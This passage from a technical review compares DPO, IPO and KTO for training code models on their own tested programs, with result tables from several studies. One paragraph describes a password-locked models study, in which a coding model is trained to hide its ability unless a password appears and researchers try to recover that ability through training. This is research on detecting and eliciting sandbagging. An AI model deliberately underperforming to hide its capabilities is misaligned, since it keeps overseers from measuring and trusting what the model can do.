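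Their method, ConSelf, first filters the problems. It groups programs that give identical outputs on every input and measures how spread out the programs are across the groups with the entropy −Σ q log q, where q is each group's share of the programs that ran. In the original leap-year sample, seven of the eight programs run and form groups of three, three and one, so the entropy is 1.00. It would be 0 if all seven agreed and 1.95 if all seven differed. ConSelf discards problems with zero entropy, which offer no contrast, and those with high entropy, where the model is probably guessing.

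It then gives each program a consensus score R. For each input, it takes the share of valid outputs that match the program's own, and R is the average of these shares. On the years 2023, 2000 and 1900, the full rule matches 7, 6 and 4 of the seven outputs, so R is 0.81. The divisible-by-4 rule scores 0.76 and the rule without the 400-year exception 0.57. The top-scoring program becomes the preferred response in up to three pairs, and its score weights the DPO loss:

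L = −E[ R(y_w) · log σ(β × margin) ]

The weight shrinks updates from doubtful pairs but can't reverse a wrong label. Suppose a fourth program had used the divisible-by-4 rule instead of the rule that omits the 400-year exception. The divisible-by-4 rule, which is wrong, would then win with a score of 0.86, and its pairs would have more weight than the correct pairs had before. Zhang, Cheng and Hu acknowledge that a model could learn to be consistent and wrong.

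They trained three models on problems from TACO and averaged pass@1 over HumanEval, MBPP, the stricter versions of both, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems:

| Training | CodeLlama 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 61.6% | 71.6% |
| Ordinary DPO on all problems | 33.7% | 60.1% | 71.8% |
| ConSelf without the entropy filter | 33.9% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
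| ConSelf without the consensus weights | 34.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| ConSelf | 35.7% | 63.3% | 74.4% |

The filter contributed more than the weights because it raised the share of pairs with a correct preferred program and a wrong rejected one. Without a strict filter, this share was only about 15% for DeepSeek-Coder, measured with official tests that the researchers used only for analysis. The strictest filter raised it to over 60% but left too few problems, and an intermediate setting gave the best model. The researchers chose that setting using TACO's test set, so the procedure as a whole probably still relied on some correct outputs.

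ConSelf needed only 6,372 pairs for DeepSeek-Coder, compared with 46,734 without the filter. The gains are modest, at one to three points, but appear in all three models. Each figure is an average of three runs.

### Which programs to pair

After the programs are labelled, a developer still has to choose which pairs to train on. In the first leap-year example, pairing the correct program with the one that has a syntax error mostly teaches the model to write valid code. Pairing it with the program that only checks divisibility by 4 targets the missing century rule. Nechnech's team prefers failing programs that contain both correct and faulty functions, because these tend to be close to correct. DSTC selects for the widest gap in quality, partly because that makes the label more reliable.

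Pairs of near-identical programs have an advantage under DPO and IPO. Any text the two programs share before their first difference has the same probability in both, so it cancels from the margin, and the update acts only from the first difference onwards. In KTO nothing cancels within a single example, so labelling a program bad lowers the probability of the whole program, including its correct parts, which can be most of it. Nechnech and colleagues repaired 74.9% of the failing programs they examined by replacing only the functions that had failed their own tests, compared with 1.2% when they replaced the same number of functions that had passed.

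The drawback is that pairs with very similar content carry the risk of likelihood displacement described earlier.

Correct programs may also be consistently longer than failing ones, because they often have extra lines for special cases. This can lead to the length bias described earlier. With 15 pairs to choose from, a developer could pick one whose programs have similar lengths, or alternate between longer and shorter winners across problems.

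Preference pairs can also be based on speed, even for problems where every sample passes. CodeDPO took the tests that the top-ranked program passed, timed each program on them, and paired the fastest with the slowest. This added 21,000 pairs to the 93,000 based on correctness. On problems that the models solved both before and after training, the new programs ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast, and 20% to 45% of them were at least 10% faster.

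Under IPO, mixing speed and correctness pairs can shrink the margin between a correct program and a failing one. If a dataset pairs a fast program with a slow one, and each of them with a failing one, the three equal target margins can't all be met, as in the three-action bandit problem. At τ = 0.1, with equal numbers of each pair, the best fit puts the slow correct program 3.3 ahead of the failing one instead of 5. A larger τ for the speed pairs would widen that lead.

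## DPO, IPO and KTO compared on self-generated programs

A pool of tested programs can supply training data for both DPO and KTO. Nechnech and colleagues trained four models with both losses, using one pool of programs per model, so their comparison is close to a controlled one.

### Close scores from one pool

The researchers kept at most one passing and one failing program from a model's eight attempts at each problem. They made a single pass over the data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. DPO and KTO both used β = 0.1, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and 10⁻⁶ for KTO.

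The table gives the number of problems solved on the two hardest tests. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 tasks, which involve many software libraries. A published score of 0.115 on this test means 17 tasks solved, and 0.128 means 19. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 268 problems. The last column is for a version of KTO that also labels each function within a program.

| Test and model | Before training | DPO | KTO | Function-level KTO |
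|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 15 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 27 | 30 | 31 | 34 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 34 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
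| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5 7B | 36 | 38 | 37 | 38 |

DPO and ordinary KTO performed about equally well. Across the four models, KTO solved 67 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks to DPO's 64, and 116 LiveCodeBench problems to DPO's 117. If two models disagree on 10% of 148 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about four tasks, and the table shows no gap between DPO and KTO larger than one task for any single model.

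Neither DPO nor KTO is consistently better on the easier tests. The 3-billion-parameter model solved four more of HumanEval's 164 problems when trained with KTO than with DPO, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about six more MBPP problems with DPO. Most of these models already solved about 80% or more of HumanEval before this training, so they had little room to improve there.

DPO had less data to learn from, though, because it can't use unpaired programs. For DeepSeek-Coder, the 6,573 programs in the pool formed about 1,555 pairs, by the earlier estimate. In batches of 16, that gives KTO about 411 updates and DPO about 97. If the 50 warm-up steps applied to DPO too, its learning rate was below its full value for about half of training.

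The Qwen pools also included 5,018 reference solutions, which a larger model had rewritten as several functions, and KTO used these as extra good examples. The paper reports no search over learning rates for either loss. The near-tie could therefore mean that the unpaired programs added little, or that DPO would have beaten KTO if trained for as many updates.

### Larger gaps in opposite directions

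Two studies from 2024 found clearer differences. In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write tests and a reference solution for each programming instruction, and discarded the tests that were inconsistent with the solution. The model to be trained then wrote 20 programs per instruction. The researchers removed any that wouldn't run, then used programs that passed every test as good examples and those that failed at least one as bad examples.

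The other study is CodeDPO, described earlier, in which Zhang and colleagues ranked programs and tests by each other. They also tried KTO in place of DPO on the same data. The table averages pass@1 over HumanEval, MBPP and the stricter versions of both:

| Study and model | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUM, CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 76.8% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| PLUM, DeepSeek-Coder Instruct | 71.8% | 74.9% | 76.2% |
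| PLUM, MagiCoder-DS | 66.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| PLUM, MagiCoder-S-DS | 71.9% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| PLUM, OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| PLUM, OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| CodeDPO, Phi-2 2.7B | 53.7% | 58.8% | 56.2% |
| CodeDPO, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 41.5% | 48.7% | 46.7% |
| CodeDPO, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 53.5% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

(The PLUM paper prints an average of 77.4% for DPO on DeepSeek-Coder, but the four scores it gives average 74.9%.)

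KTO scored higher on five of the six models tested in PLUM, with an average lead of 1.5 points across all six, while DPO scored higher on all three models tested in CodeDPO, by 2.1 to 2.6 points.

In both studies, the winning loss had an advantage unrelated to its formula. PLUM's KTO runs used every sampled program, while its DPO runs used a random selection of pairs. CodeDPO had exactly one pair per problem, so KTO had no extra programs to train on. CodeDPO's DPO loss also included a supervised term on the preferred program, which matters because a much stronger model than the ones being trained wrote the programs. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred programs alone raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 41.5% to 46.0%, nearly matching KTO. On Phi-2, it reached 56.8% and beat KTO.

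Learning rates are a less likely explanation for the conflicting results. PLUM trained KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rate the KTO team recommends for DPO, and KTO still beat DPO. CodeDPO trained its models at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the recommended rate for KTO, and DPO still beat KTO.

The choice of problems also mattered more than the choice of loss. When PLUM took problems from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, DPO and KTO made almost no difference. MagiCoder-S-DS went from 71.9% to 72.0% with DPO and stayed at 71.9% with KTO, while MagiCoder-DS fell from 66.1% to 66.0% with both.

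### Labelling each function

Nechnech and colleagues designed Step-KTOder, the function-level method in the first table, to avoid treating every part of a failing program as equally bad. It adapts an earlier method for labelling the steps of mathematical solutions.

A larger Qwen model writes tests for each function of a reference solution, and the model to be trained fills in an outline of those functions. To label one of the trained model's functions, the researchers replace the matching function in the reference solution with it and run its tests. This separates the function's errors from errors elsewhere in the program. About 83% of the testable functions had at least one valid test, and functions without one get no label.

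Let rᵢ be the log-ratio summed over the tokens of function i. With all the KTO weights at 1, the value of a function is

vᵢ = σ( β (rᵢ − z_step) ) if the function passes its tests

vᵢ = σ( β (z_step − rᵢ) ) if it fails

where z_step is a reference point for functions, like KTO's z₀ for whole responses. For a program with n functions, the loss is

L = L_KTO + (λ_step / n) · Σᵢ (1 − vᵢ)

where the sum covers the functions that have labels. The default λ_step is 1. Programs with fewer than two labelled functions use ordinary KTO, since a single label would mostly repeat the program's own.

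Take a failing program with four functions, of which only the last is faulty. At the start of training, every log-ratio and reference point is zero. Ordinary KTO then pushes down every token's log-probability with a weight of 0.25. The additional term has a weight of 0.25/4 = 0.0625, which pushes the three correct functions up and the faulty one down:

| | Whole-program term | Function term | Total |
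|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the three correct functions | −0.25 | +0.0625 | −0.1875 |
| Tokens in the faulty function | −0.25 | −0.0625 | −0.3125 |

The paper describes this as preserving the correct functions and penalising only the faulty one. But the combined loss still pushes down the probability of the correct functions, at three quarters of the original strength. Cancelling this reduction entirely would take a λ_step of 4 in this example. The researchers tried 0.5, 1 and 2, and 1 worked best.

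Models trained with function-level KTO solved at least as many problems as those trained with ordinary KTO in every row of the first table. The totals were 72 against 67 on BigCodeBench-Hard and 122 against 116 on LiveCodeBench. The paper reports relative gains, which make these differences look large. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the 11.5% gain for the smallest model is one extra task, and the 11.3% gain for the 3-billion-parameter model is two extra tasks.

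To check the result, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds:

| Test | KTO | Function-level KTO |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 0.113 ± 0.004 | 0.128 ± 0.000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.109 ± 0.006 | 0.123 ± 0.006 |

Function-level KTO won with every seed on both tests, by an average of about two tasks on one and four problems on the other. On the other five benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.002. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one training run, but it might not carry over to a different set of tasks. The team didn't repeat the DPO runs with other seeds.

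### Do the function labels find the fault?

The most convincing evidence that the labels find faults is the repair test described earlier. Replacing the functions that had failed their own tests repaired 74.9% of failing programs, compared with 32.9% when the same number of functions were replaced at random. The test doesn't measure how much a model gains from training on the labels.

Much of the gain seems to come from programs whose overall verdict disagrees with a function's label. When the researchers ignored these conflicting labels, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 17 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks and 32 LiveCodeBench problems. This is close to the 17 and 31 it solved with ordinary KTO, and below the 19 and 34 it solved with the conflicting labels included. The reason may be that a conflicting label can raise a function's probability when KTO would lower it, or the reverse, whereas an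 agreeing label only strengthens the change KTO already makes. Each run used only one seed, so a difference of two tasks is weak support for this explanation.

Function labels can't replace a label for the whole program. In one problem about matching pairs of shoes, both functions passed their tests even though the program was wrong, because one was tested only on an empty list. After training on function labels alone, the 3-billion-parameter model solved about 15 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, the same as before.

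The researchers also trained the model with KTO on labels from GPT-5.4 mini instead of test results. GPT-5.4 mini had wrongly rejected nearly half of the functions that passed the tests. The resulting model solved 14 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks and 30 LiveCodeBench problems, fewer on both benchmarks than with ordinary KTO. This is expected, because the loss lowers the probability of correct code that is wrongly labelled "fail".

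Results can also be sensitive to some of these settings. The 3-billion-parameter model's data had about 2.5 passing functions for every failing one, so the researchers raised the weight on failing programs to 2.5. HumanEval and MBPP scores didn't change, but the model solved only 13 LiveCodeBench problems, down from 34. The paper suggests that the higher weight made training emphasize avoiding failures too much. A change in output format could also explain a drop on only one benchmark, but the paper doesn't examine this.

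### Marking the changed tokens

*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), later renamed Target-DPO, locates errors by comparing a faulty program with its corrected version. GPT-4o writes a task, a program and tests, then revises the program until it passes, for up to five rounds. The passing version becomes the preferred response, and an earlier failing version becomes the rejected one.

In one example, a function should compute a sample variance but divides by the number of values instead of that number minus one. Ordinary DPO includes the entire faulty program in its loss. Target-DPO includes only the tokens on lines that are absent from the corrected version:

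−log σ( β ( s_w − s_changed ) )

where s_w is the log-ratio of the whole preferred program and s_changed is the sum of log-ratios over the changed tokens in the rejected one.

As a side effect, the Target-DPO loss also rewards the model for making the whole correct program more likely, much as supervised fine-tuning does. Suppose the two programs share their first 100 tokens, and training raises the log-probability of each of those tokens by 0.01. In ordinary DPO, these gains cancel and the margin stays the same. In Target-DPO, they count only on the preferred side, so the quantity in brackets rises by 1.

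Imitation accounts for most of the gain in the paper's own results. The table averages pass@1 over HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the DPO and Target-DPO rows include an added supervised term:

| Training | CodeQwen1.5 7B Chat | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 63.6% |
| DPO | 75.5% | 63.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected programs | 80.8% | 80.4% |
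| Target-DPO | 82.2% | 81.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone improved the two models by 3.1 and 16.8 points, and Target-DPO scored about 1.5 points higher still on both. Ordinary DPO did worse than no training, even with the supervised term. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the paired programs, which fits the earlier account of likelihood displacement. The learning rate may also have contributed. Target-DPO used 10⁻⁵, and if ordinary DPO did too, that was 20 times the usual rate for models of this size.

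KTO also did poorly when the good and bad programs were nearly identical. One PLUM experiment used the model's own passing programs as good examples and altered them to make bad ones, for instance by swapping an operator or shifting a loop by one. Training on these examples made all four models worse. MagiCoder-DS fell from 66.1% to 61.2%, whereas training with naturally failing programs had raised it to 70.9%. The model might rarely make these artificial mistakes itself, so similarity may not be the only cause.

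Nechnech's team found that Target-DPO did worse than function-level KTO on most tests. With DeepSeek-Coder, Target-DPO solved 16 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks and function-level KTO solved 19. The smallest Qwen model solved 14 LiveCodeBench problems before training and only five after Target-DPO. But the two methods differed in their training data as well as their loss. Target-DPO used its own 59,000 pairs, all written by GPT-4o, while function-level KTO used largely the trained model's own programs. The team also ran Target-DPO with LoRA at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas Wu's team had trained the whole network at 10⁻⁵. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether it is better to mark functions or tokens.

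### Preference losses against imitation

A model can also learn from its own programs by imitating the ones that pass. Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) compared this with DPO in *Code-Optimise*. They sampled 100 programs from the model for each of 384 MBPP training problems and kept the problems with at least two passing programs and one failing program. This left 183 to 261 problems, depending on the model. They randomly chose a new program or pair for each problem on every pass through the data, which reduced overfitting.

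The next table shows results on MBPP's test problems. Pass@100 is the share of problems for which at least one of 100 programs is correct:

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1, imitation | Pass@1, DPO | Pass@100 before | Pass@100, imitation | Pass@100, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 11.8% | 16.8% | 16.9% | 49.8% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| StarCoder 3B | 16.9% | 22.4% | 23.9% | 55.0% | 55.2% | 60.2% |
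| CodeLlama 7B | 21.4% | 24.3% | 30.2% | 65.2% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 23.7% | 26.7% | 34.1% | 67.6% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

DPO and imitation had equal pass@1 on the smallest model, but DPO's lead grew to 7.4 points on the largest. Imitating only the fastest quarter of the passing programs worked slightly better than imitating all of them, and it beat DPO by one point on the smallest model. DPO also raised pass@100 on every model, whereas imitation lowered it on three of the four. Imitation made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve, while DPO also let them solve more problems within 100 attempts.

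Some of DPO's advantage may come from learning when to stop. The median length of a correct program from CodeLlama 13B was 223 characters before training, 523 after imitation and 126 after DPO. The model's own samples often continued past the answer with example calls or the start of another problem, and imitation reinforced this. Gee and colleagues used the same low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for both methods, which may have limited how well imitation performed.

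PLUM provides a similar comparison for KTO. Supervised fine-tuning on the passing programs lowered the average score of four of the six models, while KTO on the same programs plus the failing ones raised all six. OpenCodeInterpreter-CL started at 64.9% and scored 58.2% after fine-tuning and 65.9% after KTO. Failing programs therefore seem useful in their own right when the passing ones come from the model itself. When a stronger model supplies the passing programs, as in CodeDPO and Target-DPO, supervised fine-tuning helps much more and the preference loss adds less.

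### Whose programs, and how fresh

The PLUM team also trained four models with KTO on programs from other models:

| Model trained | Before training | Own programs | Other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 76.8% | 79.3% | 77.3% to 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder Instruct | 71.8% | 76.2% | 74.0% to 76.0% |
| MagiCoder-DS | 66.1% | 70.9% | 67.0% to 68.6% |
| MagiCoder-S-DS | 71.9% | 76.0% | 73.8% to 75.8% |

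A model's own programs worked best in every case, but often only by a fraction of a point. The other models had 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, and the larger ones weren't consistently better sources. Nechnech's team found a similarly small effect when they trained DeepSeek-Coder on a Qwen model's programs. With KTO, it solved 17 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks instead of 18 and 30 LiveCodeBench problems instead of 34, but it solved two more HumanEval problems.

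Sampling new programs during training also helped a little. PLUM tested this on 180 LeetCode problems:

| | CodeQwen1.5 Chat | MagiCoder-DS |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61 | 35 |
| DPO, fixed samples | 66 | 40 |
| DPO, renewed samples | 67 | 42 |
| KTO, fixed samples | 64 | 41 |
| KTO, renewed samples | 67 | 41 |

Models trained with renewed samples solved between zero and three more problems than those trained offline. The paper concludes that renewed sampling does better, but these differences are too small to establish that. After renewal, the DPO and KTO versions of one model solved the same number of problems, and those of the other model differed by one.

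*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) used repeated rounds of DPO to compensate for weaker labels. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on APPS, feedback from a stronger model gave better results in the first round than feedback from DeepSeek-Coder's own most consistent answers. After several rounds, its own feedback gave comparable results.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied repeated DPO in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model to write good programs only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it imitated a much weaker model, Pythia 1B. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password, by training on whether the model's programs solved problems from APPS and MBPP.

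In each of 12 rounds, iterated DPO sampled two programs for each of about 1,100 problems, trained on the pairs with different results, and made the current model the new reference. Expert iteration repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its best programs. Both methods recovered most of the coding ability. The team also tried PPO but had difficulty getting it to work. DPO's sensitivity was hard to predict, so they tried three learning rates and chose the best.

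The model's initial performance limited training, because problems that a model almost never solves yield hardly any preference pairs. When the researchers locked the model to produce random tokens instead of weak programs, training could not find good answers to reinforce. The experiment also tested an ability the model already had, so it doesn't show how well DPO would teach a new one.

More detailed scores didn't solve the problem. The team had GPT-3.5 rate each program and weighted the DPO loss by the difference in ratings. This sped up training at first, but performance on code eventually declined because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

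PPO looked stronger than DPO in the study by Ivison and colleagues described earlier. Based on the reported averages, its lead was about 3 points on programming, larger than on any other skill. But the study used general preference datasets and a learned reward model, so it doesn't show how PPO and DPO compare when tests grade a model's own programs.

All these experiments score a model on single functions or short programs. An agent that repairs software reads files, makes edits and runs tests over many steps, and one good or bad label for the whole session gives little information about which step mattered. Function-level labels wouldn't transfer directly, because an agent's steps depend on one another and have no reference versions to swap in. The *Bathys* results described earlier, where KTO did better than DPO, come from web-search agents, so they are only indirect evidence about software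 agents.

### The missing IPO runs

None of these studies trained a model with IPO. PLUM cites the original IPO paper but reports results only for DPO and KTO. Gee's team also cites it but chose DPO because it was simple and widely used. Greenblatt's team used DPO as its only preference loss. The case for IPO on self-generated programs therefore rests on the calculation in the previous section and on experiments with other kinds of data.

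IPO's finite target would hardly matter in the experiments by Nechnech's team, because the model saw each pair once and DPO made few updates at a low learning rate. It could matter more in CodeDPO and *Code-Optimise*, which allowed up to 10 and 30 passes through the data.

The *Code-Optimise* results show no sign of the harm that IPO is meant to prevent. If DPO had concentrated nearly all the probability on a few programs, we would expect pass@100 to fall, but it rose on all four models. It may have helped that the team drew new pairs on each pass and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. IPO might still help a developer who has few programs per problem and trains on the same pairs repeatedly.

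A fair test would give DPO and IPO the same pairs and tune β and τ separately. It would also need more than the 148 problems in BigCodeBench-Hard. If two models disagree on 10% of problems, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 2.6 percentage points with 148 problems and 1 point with 1,000. Reporting pass@100 as well as pass@1 would show whether IPO's finite target preserves a variety of correct programs that DPO loses.
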